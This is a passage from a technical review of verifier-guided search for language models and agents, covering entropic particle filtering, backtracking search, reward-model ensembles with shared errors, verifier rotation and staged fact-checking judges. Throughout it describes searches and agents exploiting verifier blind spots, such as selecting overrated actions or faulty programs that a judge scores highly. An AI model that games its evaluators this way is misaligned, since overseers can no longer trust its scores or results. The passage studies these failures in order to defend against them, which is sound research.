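The ESS is N when all N particles have equal probabilities, and 1 when one particle has a probability of 1. In one of their examples, four particles have probabilities of 96%, 1%, 2% and 1%. The ESS is 1.08, and independent draws would fill all four places with copies of the first particle 85% of the time.

Their correction, entropic particle filtering, raises the temperature of the draw when variety is low. At step t of at most T, the temperature is (N/ESS)(1 − t/T). The correction applies only during the first half of the steps, and only when the ESS is at most half of N. At the start of a run, it would raise the temperature in the four-particle example to about 3.7 and reduce the first particle's share from 96% to 52%.

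The method also replaces independent draws with systematic resampling, which spaces the draws evenly, so every particle receives exactly one copy when all scores are equal. An optional look-ahead generates one further step for each particle, multiplies the particle's probability by that step's score, and discards the step.

### Results of the entropic correction

The correction helped most with smaller models and harder problems, but not always. The table shows accuracy on AIME without look-ahead, averaged over budgets of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 particles.

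| Base policy and year | Ordinary particle filtering (%) | Entropic particle filtering (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2024 | 9.0 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2024 | 21.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2025 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2025 | 19.8 | 25.1 |

On 128 problems from MATH-500, accuracy rose from 60.2% to 66.4% with the smaller model and from 70.3% to 71.1% with the larger one. Accuracy did not improve on easy GSM8K problems.

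Keeping alternatives alive helps little if the token limit is too short for them to develop. With Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per solution, entropic filtering scored 18.9% and ordinary filtering 20.0%. With a limit of about 12,000 tokens, entropic filtering scored 38.9% and ordinary filtering 26.6%. Ordinary filtering tended to settle on shorter solutions, while entropic filtering produced both short and long ones.

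With 32 particles and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correction raised the average time per AIME problem from 198 to 272 seconds, or 37%. Look-ahead raised it to 304 seconds. Adjusting the temperature takes almost no computation, so most of the 37% increase probably comes from the longer solutions.

Giannone and colleagues also tried a weaker PRM that was even more overconfident, and the correction still helped, but they acknowledge that it cannot repair "a consistently inaccurate signal". Raising the temperature gives a sound alternative more time to reach a high score, which doesn't help if the PRM scores it too low throughout. Their experiments also used the same PRM to choose the final answer, so a sound solution could be kept at every step and still not be chosen.

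### A search that can erase steps

Neither a beam nor a particle filter can recover a partial solution after discarding its last copy. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proposes a search that can backtrack. Its verifier estimates the value of a partial text, which is the average final reward if the base policy writes the rest. For answers that are either right or wrong, this is the probability of finishing correctly.

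The aim is to sample complete texts in proportion to their probability under the base policy multiplied by their reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, this yields only correct answers and preserves the base policy's variety. Always choosing the option with the highest value can do badly even when the values are exact. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a case with 20 binary choices in which taking the higher-value option at the first choice leads to a reward of 1/512. The other option leads to most of the high rewards, but its average value is lower because it usually leads to no reward. Sampling in proportion to reward gives an average reward of at least 1/3.

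For their main guarantee, they assume that the estimated value V̂ of every partial text is within a fixed factor of the true value V:

1/(1 + ε) ≤ V̂/V ≤ 1 + ε

Even small verifier errors add up if the search only moves forward. Suppose a model writes strings of a's and b's, and the verifier overrates every string that ends in "a" by 10%. The model then writes "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 10,000 letters, this produces about 238 extra a's, nearly five standard deviations above the correct average.

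In another example, the verifier's score depends only on the steps before the latest one. It therefore cannot help the model choose the next step, but it can show later that a step was bad. A search that only moves forward cannot use this information.

The proposed method, called VGB, takes a random walk through the tree of partial texts. From its current position, it can add a step or erase the last one, with these weights:

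- adding a step: the base policy's probability of that step × V̂ of the longer text
- erasing the last step: V̂ of the current text

The walk stays where it is half the time so that it settles into a stable distribution. Otherwise, it picks each move with probability proportional to its weight. If all values are exact, the weights for adding a step sum to the weight for erasing one, so half of all moves go back. But if the verifier gave the current text a value of 0.6 and gives each of its two equally likely continuations only 0.1, the weight for going back is 0.6 and the weight for each continuation is 0.05. The walk then erases the last step in 86% of its moves from there.

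### Why intermediate errors cancel

The walk behaves as if each link in the tree had a fixed weight, the same in both directions, equal to the base policy's probability of the longer text multiplied by V̂ of that text. In the long run, the walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of the links there. A complete text has only one link, so the walk visits it in proportion to its base probability multiplied by its final score. If that score is the exact reward, errors at intermediate steps affect how long the walk takes but not which complete texts it eventually returns.

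If the final score comes from the same imperfect verifier, the walk favors complete texts that the verifier overrates. But each solution is then affected by one verifier error instead of the product of errors over all steps. In the long run, the walk applies only as much selection pressure as a single draw from complete answers weighted by that score.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, with exact final rewards, the walk needs a number of moves that grows roughly with H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the length of the text in steps and 1 + ε is the factor by which the verifier's values may be wrong. The walk may stop at an incomplete text, and repeating it until it returns a complete one raises the total to roughly H³. A modified walk needs about H². For 30 steps, H² is 900 and H³ is 27,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Verifier values that are wrong by a factor of ten raise the bound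 on the number of moves 10,000-fold.

They also prove a weaker guarantee that holds without exact final rewards and when the verifier's errors are limited only on average. It ensures that most texts the ideal method would return keep a reasonable chance of appearing. The bound on the number of moves then grows roughly as H⁵.

### Small tests of backtracking

The experiments used a simpler version of the walk that stops at the first complete text. This saves time but can bias the results. The tasks were also much simpler than those of an agent:

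- A small model wrote 32-character strings of balanced brackets, starting from unusual openings. On one such opening, no setting of a block-by-block best-of-n search was better than backtracking in both accuracy and variety.
- Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. The error in the distribution of their lengths was 69.8 with backtracking and 92.2 with forward-only sampling, but the variety of the test cases was about the same.
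- The same model wrote 32-token English passages without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, found the results more coherent with backtracking.

These tests involve repeated choices and support the claim that backtracking reduces accumulated error. Several had an exact final check available, so they do not show how well backtracking works when a flawed verifier also approves the finished text. Backtracking usually needed more computation than forward-only sampling.

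VGB is also hard to run in parallel, since each move depends on the last. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) finds that the parallel running time of particle filtering grows in proportion to H, while that of VGB grows at least as fast as H². It also gives conditions under which particle filtering succeeds with an imperfect PRM, so a guarantee doesn't require backtracking.

### What happens when the verifier is consistently wrong

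The methods rely on different assumptions about the verifier's errors. The table compares the methods for a verifier that always overrates the same kind of flawed solution.

| Method | Errors it is meant for | Effect of a consistent preference for flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin search | Errors shared by similar candidates | May keep a sound alternative, but only if its score is close enough |
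| Particle filtering | Moderate errors in otherwise useful scores | The flawed kind gains a larger share at every step |
| Entropic particle filtering | Overconfidence in early steps | The takeover is slower, but the preference remains |
| Backtracking | Values wrong by a limited factor | An exact final check corrects it, possibly after a very long search |

An independent final check would help all four methods, because it could reject overrated solutions that the search returns. But it can accept a sound solution only if one is still available. Backtracking has an advantage because it can return to a path it has left, whereas a beam or particle filter can continue only the paths it has kept.

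That advantage depends on the limited-factor assumption. Suppose the base policy has a one-in-a-million chance of completing a flawed partial solution correctly, but the verifier estimates 50%. The estimate is wrong by a factor of 500,000, so the bound on the search time is useless. The search also fails if the verifier gives a value of zero to the only partial solution that leads to the right answer, because the walk never enters it.

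### Reversible and irreversible actions

All of these experiments searched over text, which a program can copy or erase freely. An agent's actions are often harder to reverse, because deleting an action from the agent's record does not undo its effects. The agent may be able to close a page, restore a file from a saved version or empty a shopping basket, but it cannot take back a message that someone has read, and a payment or a published document may be just as hard to undo.

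Backtracking would be especially risky with such actions. For a 20-step task, H² is 400, so the walk may make hundreds of moves and repeat the same step many times. If one of those steps sends an email, the recipient could receive several versions. A particle filter would need a separate copy of the website or file system for each particle, with every copy isolated from the real one.

Developers can still use these methods for the reversible part of a task. An agent can compare drafts, test code in an isolated environment and browse a shop without ordering anything. If each of 20 steps carries a 2% risk of an irreversible mistake, 67% of runs avoid all such mistakes. If two of the steps are irreversible and the agent repairs every mistake at the other 18, the figure rises to 96%.

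The agent makes these repairs only if the verifier gives its mistakes a low score. Before an irreversible action, it therefore needs a check that does not share the errors of the verifier that guided the search.

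## Combining verifiers: an audit of a five-judge ensemble

One possible check is to score every candidate with several verifiers and combine the results. An action that one verifier overrates then gains less, unless the others overrate it too. An ensemble is meant to make the score more accurate without shrinking the candidate pool or softening selection. Its value depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

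### Three ways to combine scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the scores of an ensemble of reward models: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty that grows when the members disagree. The experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and took a separate reward model's score as the measure of true quality. Ensembles almost always did better than a single reward model. Strong selection did not lower true quality under the minimum or the penalty, but it did under the mean when 25% of the training labels were wrong.

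Suppose five judges score four actions for the boot-buying agent. The penalty in the last column is one standard deviation of the five scores.

| Action | Five scores | True quality | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the footwear menu | 80, 75, 75, 75, 70 | 75 | 75 | 70 | 72 |
| Filter by size 42 | 95, 95, 95, 95, 30 | 95 | 82 | 30 | 56 |
| Click banner A | 95, 95, 95, 50, 50 | 50 | 77 | 50 | 55 |
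| Click banner B | 92, 90, 90, 90, 88 | 20 | 90 | 88 | 89 |

Three judges wrongly give banner A a high score. The mean ranks it above the footwear menu, while the minimum and the penalty rank the menu higher. But those two rules also wrongly rank the menu above the size filter, because one judge badly underrates the filter. All five judges wrongly give banner B a high score, and every rule ranks it first.

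Averaging cannot remove common-mode error, the part of an error that all members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found it in ensembles of reward models used both to train language models and to choose among finished answers. Members with different pretraining seeds (the random starting points of the original training) made a better ensemble than members that differed only in later fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble beat a single model, but some exploits survived even in the more varied ensembles because every member made similar errors.

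### How many independent judges an ensemble is worth

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) analyzes how much averaging helps when judges' errors are correlated. Suppose each of J judges has error variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ.

1. The sum of the J errors has variance Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ², from J variances and J(J−1) covariances.
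2. The mean is this sum divided by J, so its variance is the same expression divided by J², or σ²(1 + (J−1)ρ)/J.
3. The mean of N independent judges would have variance σ²/N. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ)

Five judges with an error correlation of ρ = 0.5 are therefore equivalent to 5/3, or about 1.7, independent judges. A hundred such judges are equivalent to just under two, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

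In the earlier example of eight equally good actions and noise of 10 points, the winning score is 14 points too high with one verifier. Averaging five judges with independent errors would reduce this excess to 6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess is still 11 points, so making five times as many verifier calls removes less than a quarter of it.

### Why agreement cannot reveal a shared error

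Each judge's error can have a part shared with the other judges and a part of its own. Averaging the scores shrinks the individual parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. Disagreement between judges depends only on the individual parts, so it mainly measures error that averaging already reduces. The judges can therefore disagree widely even when their mean score is accurate, or agree closely on a wrong score.

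Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot tell from the scores alone which case applies. If a candidate's true quality rises by some amount h and every judge's error on it falls by h, the scores stay the same. The five scores near 90 for banner B are equally consistent with a page whose true quality is 90 and which the judges assess correctly, and with a page whose true quality is 20 and which all five overrate by about 70. Telling these apart requires outside evidence of quality or an assumption about how the judges err.

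When a stronger judge serves as the outside standard, its own mistakes look like an error that all the other judges share. In a simulation, the true variance of the ensemble's error was 0.625, but a noisy standard raised the estimate to as much as 1.626. Using two standards with independent errors brought the estimate back to about 0.623. Real standards may not have independent errors or even agree with each other. When Afrin and Shihab tried two reward models from different model families, the models' scores on open-ended prompts had a correlation of −0.21.

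Shared error also limits how well the ensemble chooses. Regret is the gap in true quality between the best candidate in the pool and the selected one. If the ensemble's error is normally distributed with variance v, the average regret among K candidates is at most

2√(2v log K)

The selected candidate has the highest combined score, so it can be worse than the best candidate only by as much as its error exceeds the best candidate's error. That difference is no larger than the gap between the highest and lowest errors in the pool, each of which is on average at most √(2v log K) from zero. If a judge scores every candidate too low by the same amount, that bias adds nothing to regret because it cancels out.

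With eight candidates and errors of 10 points, the bound on regret is 41 points for one judge, 32 for five judges with a correlation of 0.5, and 18 for five independent ones. Actual regret is usually far smaller. In simulations of 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and pool size, average regret never exceeded 12% of the bound.

The bound also covers a search that proposes new candidates in response to earlier scores, provided that the errors still average zero and have equally light tails given everything so far. Once a shared error has led an agent onto unfamiliar pages, the errors may no longer meet this condition. Even when they do, the bound covers only one selection from the whole pool, not the total harm from many irreversible choices.

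### Five judges and 32 answers

For their main audit, Afrin and Shihab had SmolLM2-360M, a very small language model, write 32 answers to each of 320 GSM8K problems. Five reward models judged the answers: three versions of one DeBERTa model, one model based on Gemma and one based on Mistral. The researchers used 200 problems to fit the combination rules and estimate errors, and kept the other 120 for the test. They measured true quality by exact match with the known answer, so the measure couldn't be distorted by a learned model's errors.

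The audit tested all 31 possible panels of one to five judges on the same answers, to separate the effect of a panel's size from that of its membership. Quality was measured on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. Compared with the average single judge, the full panel raised the quality of selected answers by 0.028 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.058) and reduced the overstatement of their scores by 0.107 (0.080 to 0.139). The reduction in overstatement is much better established than the gain in quality.

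The audit also compared six rules on the full panel. Covariance weighting weights the judges to minimize the variance of the combined error on the fitting problems. CARE is meant to estimate and remove hidden influences that several judges share. The table converts the reported accuracies into numbers of problems.

| Rule | Correct selections out of 120 |
|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen beforehand | 9 |
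| CARE | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean minus disagreement penalty | 13 |
| Covariance weighting | 13 |
| Perfect verifier | 44 |

No rule clearly beat the plain mean. On overstatement, every rule except covariance weighting did worse than the mean, including the minimum and the penalty that had worked best for Coste and colleagues. The size of the pool may be one reason. A search through 12,500 answers is much more likely than a smaller search to find one that a few judges overrate so strongly that the mean is too high.

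The ensemble's scores were thus considerably more accurate, but its choices were only slightly better. It failed to choose a correct answer on 32 of the 44 problems that had one. The task was hard for the judges because only about 3% of the small model's answers were correct, and results with a stronger model could differ. The audit covers one type of problem, one answer-writing model and a single choice per problem, so it provides no evidence about compounding.

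An earlier audit by the same researchers used two small answer-writing models and a separate reward model as the standard. Going from one judge to four cut overstatement by 33% and 46%, but regret by only 10% and 16%. The four judges counted as about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, since errors in the reward model look like errors the judges share. The researchers also tested only one four-judge panel.

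They also derived a statistical guarantee for the selected answer that does not assume normal errors. With the 80 problems set aside for it, the guarantee was too loose to exclude any possible error. They estimate that a useful version would need about 100,000 pairs of answers.

### Different developers, similar mistakes

Choosing judges from different developers might reduce the correlation. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges classified how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether the first implies the second. Kohli compared their labels with the majority label from 100 people.

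On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more similar judges could not raise that figure above about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that judge requires known answers. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of items. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong.

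The three most correlated pairs of judges were all models from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of judges to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Methods that weight the judges by estimated accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting. A method based on the error correlations closed 21% of the gap on one data set but did worse than a simple vote on another.

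Some of the measured overlap may come from the human labels, since a doubtful label counts as an error for every judge that disagrees with it. But doubtful labels are unlikely to explain most of the overlap. The effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and it was 1.99 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is fixed.

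*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same tendency across many more models. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so newer judges will not necessarily make a more independent panel.

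This also affects which verifier to choose for a given base policy. Kim and colleagues found that using one model's answers to grade the others overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer as the grading model. A verifier from the same family as the base policy is therefore likely to approve some of the mistakes the policy makes most often.

### Ensembles that choose much better answers

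Despite these overlaps, ensembles can improve results substantially. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) describes Weaver, a system that combines 33 reward models and language-model judges. Weaver turns their scores into yes-or-no votes, discards poor verifiers and estimates the accuracy of the rest, mostly from how often they agree. It needs known answers for only about 1% of the questions.

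With 100 answers per question from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy on four sets of mathematics and exam questions. A single answer was right 68.4% of the time, and choosing answers by the plain mean of ten highly ranked reward models gave 69.1%. A perfect verifier would have reached 91.9%.

The 18.6-point lead over the plain mean overstates what the weights contribute, because the two ensembles contain different verifiers. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the same answers with a plain mean of the wider set of verifiers. On the 70-billion-parameter model's answers, that mean scored only 1.0 to 6.5 points below Weaver, depending on the question set.

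The paper's own method, FUSE, needs no known answers. It sets each verifier's threshold for a "yes" so that the remaining errors look as independent as possible, estimates accuracy from patterns among groups of three verifiers, and fits weights using those estimates. The table compares the methods, in per cent. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, Humanity's Last Exam contains very difficult expert questions, and IMO Shortlist contains modified olympiad problems.

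| Method | GPQA | MATH-500 | Humanity's Last Exam | IMO Shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random answer | 42.9 | 78.0 | 52.1 | 53.3 |
| Best single verifier | 59.1 | 87.2 | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| Plain mean | 60.1 | 92.4 | 51.4 | 63.8 |
| Weaver | 66.4 | 93.4 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| FUSE | 66.8 | 92.8 | 54.3 | 63.8 |

For the exam column, Lee and colleagues kept only the 649 questions that the answer-writing model had solved at least once in 50 attempts. On these questions, the plain mean and Weaver did slightly worse than a random pick, and even FUSE gained only 2.2 points, about one standard error of a single accuracy figure. On the olympiad problems, the verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent, the conditions under which a plain mean works best.

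Both weighting methods learn from agreement among the verifiers, so they depend on assumptions about shared error. If most of the verifiers overrate the same kind of wrong answer, their agreement makes them look accurate and can increase their weight.

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025), in *Multi-Agent Verification*, varied their verifiers' instructions instead of using many different models. They prompted two language models to act as 20 verifiers, each of which approves or rejects an answer on one aspect, such as its logic or its units. The agent picks the answer with the most approvals. With 256 answers per MATH problem, a subset of these verifiers reached 69% accuracy, while a single reward model and majority voting each leveled off at around 61%.

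Combining varied verifiers beat calling the best one repeatedly in seven of eight comparisons, but mostly by less than 3 points. In the eighth, on 100 science questions, repeating the best verifier scored 6 points higher. These studies all measured the accuracy of a single choice among finished answers. Rising accuracy suggests exploitation did not outweigh the benefits of search, but none of the studies tracked how far the chosen answers' scores exceeded their true quality.

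### Counting the extra verifier calls

An ensemble multiplies the number of scores by the number of judges. The boot-buying agent makes 160 verifier calls in a 20-step run with one verifier, 800 with five and 5,280 with 33. Once the scores exist, taking their minimum or subtracting a penalty adds almost no computation.

At a low budget, verifier calls may be better used to generate more candidates. When Lifshitz and colleagues counted calls to both the answer-writing model and the verifiers, their ensemble did worse than the simpler methods at small budgets and overtook them only at larger ones. Kohli's results suggest limiting the size of the panel, since five judges provided 90% as many effective votes as all nine.

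Giving one reward model several output layers, or heads, that each produce a score takes less compute than using several separate models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tested three heads as the reward for training a language model and found that they reduced overoptimization compared with a single score. But the heads share almost the whole network, so they probably share more errors than separately trained models do.

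Weaver's full ensemble needs about 35 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations to judge 100 answers to one question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the ensemble's combined scores. This model kept about 98% of the ensemble's accuracy and cut the total computation, including generating the answers, by about 97%. However, the search then relies on a single fixed verifier again. Lee and colleagues warn that such a model may become unreliable on questions unlike its training data. A search could also exploit its errors in imitating the ensemble.

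### Two verifiers inside a tree search

In the experiment closest to a search-based agent, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025, *Don't Get Lost in the Trees*) averaged two verifiers at every step of a search over mathematical solutions. They had noticed that a verifier often gave very different scores to equally correct solutions. Such noise can make a search jump between partial solutions and leave many unfinished.

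The GSM8K experiment used best-first search, which always extends the highest-scoring partial solution, and merged steps with the same meaning. Adding the second verifier raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.8%, about 16 more problems out of 1,319, with no increase in generated text. The table gives the results for 500 MATH problems, without merging.

| Search method | Accuracy, one verifier (%) | Accuracy, mean of two (%) | Extra generated tokens |
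|---|---|---|---|
| Best-first search | 38.2 | 38.8 | 17% |
| Beam search | 37.8 | 38.6 | 15% |
| A variant of A* search | 37.2 | 38.0 | 32% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 37.4 | 39.4 | 13% |

The gains are between 3 and 10 problems out of 500. All four searches improved, but they used the same problems and verifiers, so they are not independent confirmations. Wang and colleagues ran the two verifiers in parallel on separate devices, which saves time but doubles the scoring computation for each step.

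This test does involve repeated selection, and it suggests that averaging remains useful in that setting. It did not measure whether the selected steps were overrated, or test taking the minimum score or penalizing disagreement. The same two verifiers scored every step, so any error they shared could recur throughout the search. Changing verifiers between steps might interrupt an error that only some of them make.

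Over a long run, the errors that all judges share limit how much an ensemble can help. Suppose a single verifier causes an irreversible mistake on 2% of steps, and half of these mistakes come from errors that every available judge shares. An ensemble that prevented the other half would raise the share of 30-step runs without an irreversible mistake from 55% to 74%. Adding more judges with the same shared errors would not raise it further. Catching the remaining mistakes would take evidence from outside the panel, such as a record of the true result.

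## Using a different verifier at each step

An ensemble uses the same panel of verifiers at every step, so a search that finds a weakness in the panel can exploit it until the run ends. Changing the verifier between steps could interrupt this. Whether that improves the run depends on what the new verifier examines and whether its mistakes differ from those of the previous one.

### Three designs

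Suppose the boot-buying agent's first verifier has sent it to a page of full-price sandals. Under step-only rotation, a new verifier scores the next eight actions without rescoring anything before them, so it picks the best action on the sandals page.

Under rotation with rechecking, the new verifier also checks the earlier steps. It can detect that the page sells no boots and send the agent back.

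In separate estimation, one verifier picks the action and the other scores only that action. The agent still clicks the banner, but the recorded score is more realistic.

### Double Q-learning corrects the estimate, not the choice

Separate estimation is best known from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Q-learning estimates the value Q of each action, meaning the total reward that follows it, with later rewards counting for less. After an action that earns reward r and leads to situation s′, the program moves its estimate for that action towards

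r + γQ(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q(s′, a)

Here γ is the discount on later rewards. The same function picks a* and estimates its value, so an error that leads it to pick a* also inflates the estimate. Double Q-learning trains a second function, Q′, on different experience and uses r + γQ′(s′, a*) instead. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* that the first function still chooses a*.

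In the earlier example of eight equally good actions and noise of 10 points, the first verifier's score for the highest-scoring action is 14 points too high on average. A second verifier with independent errors scores that action correctly on average, but this doesn't change which action the agent takes. If the two verifiers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score is still 7 points too high on average.

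When actions differ in quality, the second score slightly underestimates the best action's value. *Cross Learning in Deep Q-Networks* (2020) derives this from the score's expected value, which is a weighted average over all the actions that might be selected, including some that are worse than the best.

In Q-learning, the corrected estimate does change later choices, because the program learns the values of earlier actions from it. Van Hasselt and his co-authors found that in two Atari games where the standard algorithm's overestimation was extreme, its scores dropped when the overestimation began, while a double version learned more stably. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) trains two functions that evaluate each other's choices. It overestimated less than the earlier double version and outperformed it in aggregate across 57 games.

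A search agent with fixed verifiers does not learn in this way, so the second score helps only if the program acts on it, for example by backtracking when the score is low. The second verifier then takes part in selection, so the actions that pass tend to be ones it overrates too.

### One blind spot for 20 steps, or 20 chances of one

Suppose each verifier has a 10% chance of having a blind spot that the search can exploit. If one verifier scores all 20 steps, 10% of runs are exposed at every step and the rest are not exposed at all. With 20 independent verifiers, one per step, the chance of exposure at every step is negligible (0.1^20), but 88% of runs (1 − 0.9^20) are exposed at one or more steps.

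The average number of exposed steps is two in both cases. Rotation spreads them over more runs, so its effect depends on how many exposed steps it takes to cause harm.

| Exposed steps needed for harm | Runs harmed, one verifier | Runs harmed, 20 verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 88% |
| 2 | 10% | 61% |
| 3 | 10% | 32% |
| 4 | 10% | 13% |
| 5 | 10% | 4% |
| 3 in a row | 10% | 1.6% |

Step-only rotation therefore helps when an agent must exploit verifiers over many steps to cause harm, and hurts when a single bad step, such as a wrong payment, is enough. Alternating between two verifiers gives intermediate results, with 19% of runs meeting at least one blind spot and 1% exposed at every step. Verifiers with correlated errors, like many of those in ensembles, provide less variety than the same number of independent verifiers.

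A blind spot can last for a whole search. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, ran a search for Python programs over 12 rounds of eight candidates. Half of each candidate's score came from tests and half from a language-model judge, Claude Opus 4.8. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 candidates received high scores but failed tests hidden from the search. The winning program also merged intervals that do not touch, such as 1–2 and 3–4, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason for a perfect score.

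A smaller judge from the same developer, Claude Haiku 4.5, overrated only 4 of 96 candidates in this way. Switching to it partway through might have ended the exploitation, although Gozel did not test that. When the judges were asked to solve the task themselves, the smaller one succeeded in all three attempts and the larger one in one of three. Such a trial costs pennies and can help developers choose verifiers. On another task, both judges failed every attempt, so alternating between them would probably have offered less protection.

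### Rechecking and false rejections

If each verifier also rechecks the earlier steps, fewer mistakes survive, provided the agent can repair the ones that are found. It can't repair some mistakes, such as a payment it has already made. Assume that each verifier has a 10% chance of a blind spot that makes it miss every exploited step, and otherwise finds them all. An early mistake then survives only if every later verifier also has a blind spot. After 20 steps, 10% of runs still contain an undetected mistake, because only one verifier has examined the last step. One more independent check of the finished run lowers this to 1%.

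The record of a failed run often contains the evidence needed to catch the mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error before the failure. No agent acted on it in 88% of those runs, or about 63% of all failed runs.

Step-only rotation would not use such warnings. *Don't Read the Log* (2026) describes a related problem in agents that generate and repair video clips. A judge accepted 72% of failed clips at the first check because a log recorded success. Accepted clips were never sent back for repair, so no repair method could raise the true success rate above 28%.

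However, rechecking creates more chances to reject sound work. Over 20 steps, verifiers that re-examine every earlier step make 190 additional judgments. If each judgment has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound step, an error-free run triggers 3.8 false alarms on average. The agent then uses computation on unnecessary repairs and may replace good steps with bad ones.

*Vestrum* (2026), which presents a system that learns where to place checks in an agent's workflow, describes one check that did more harm than good and one that helped. On one memory benchmark, an auditor rewrote 82 of 120 finished answers, repairing 5 and breaking 9. A narrower check, which compared each note with its source when the agent wrote it, repaired 17 of the 18 notes it examined during development. Rechecking seems safer when the verifier compares a claim with evidence than when it freely rewrites finished work.

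How strict a recheck should be depends on what happens after an error. The proof search in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) stops when it accepts a proof, so a false acceptance is final. It therefore requires all 16 judgments to approve the proof, eight from each of two versions of a model. If each judgment independently had a 95% chance of approving a valid proof, only 44% of valid proofs would pass. This may be acceptable for a search that can write more proofs, or for an agent that can propose another action before doing anything irreversible.

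### Second-stage judges in a fact-checking study

The blind-spot example assumes independent verifiers. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this assumption holds for a judge and a second stage that can overrule it. The judge read each of 300 claims with a fixed set of passages and chose one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough information.

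The second stage used the same passages but not the judge's verdict. Two model roles proposed quotations for or against the claim. An auditor model then judged what each quotation showed, without information about which role had proposed it or for which side. If the accepted quotations settled the claim, a program derived a verdict from them that replaced the judge's. Otherwise the judge's verdict stood.

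Pavlíček and colleagues measured shared error as

κ = (c − e)/(1 − e)

where c is the share of claims on which both stages are right or both are wrong, and e is the share expected from independent stages with the same accuracies. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means that they err on the same claims. The table orders the combinations by κ, with model sizes in billions of parameters (B). Repairs and overturned verdicts are numbers of claims.

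| First judge | Proposers | Auditor | κ | Repaired | Correct verdicts overturned | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Qwen 9B | 0.34 | 37 | 7 | 10.0 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | 0.43 | 28 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B, Nemotron 30B | Gemma 31B | 0.49 | 28 | 8 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 27B | Gemma 31B | 0.54 | 27 | 6 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 27B | 0.56 | 18 | 7 | 3.7 |
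| Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | Qwen 9B | 0.65 | 16 | 7 | 3.0 |

The second stage helped most when its errors differed most from the judge's. This result is exploratory. It comes from six combinations, and κ and the gain are calculated from the same verdicts, so they are not independent. The 27B judge also made more mistakes than the 9B judge, which left more for the second stage to correct. Among the four combinations that start with the 27B judge, only the one with the lowest κ had a notably larger gain.

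Model family did not predict independence. The 27B Qwen judge and the Gemma judge had a κ of 0.78, while the two Qwen judges of different sizes had 0.52. How readily a model reached a verdict mattered more. The 27B judge answered "not enough information" on 151 claims, compared with 93 for the 9B judge. In one case, the 27B judge gave this answer because a passage about two men jailed for throwing bacon at a mosque did not name them. A 9B auditor accepted the same passage as sufficient.

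The second stage overturned 3.8% to 5.1% of the judge's correct verdicts. If a second verifier replaced 4% of correct choices with wrong ones at each of 20 steps, only 44% of otherwise correct runs would keep every correct choice. The combination with the largest gain reached 186 correct verdicts, the same as the 9B judge alone, but used more than five times as many tokens, so choosing a better first verifier would have helped as much. The two combinations that started with the 9B judge reached 195 and 197.

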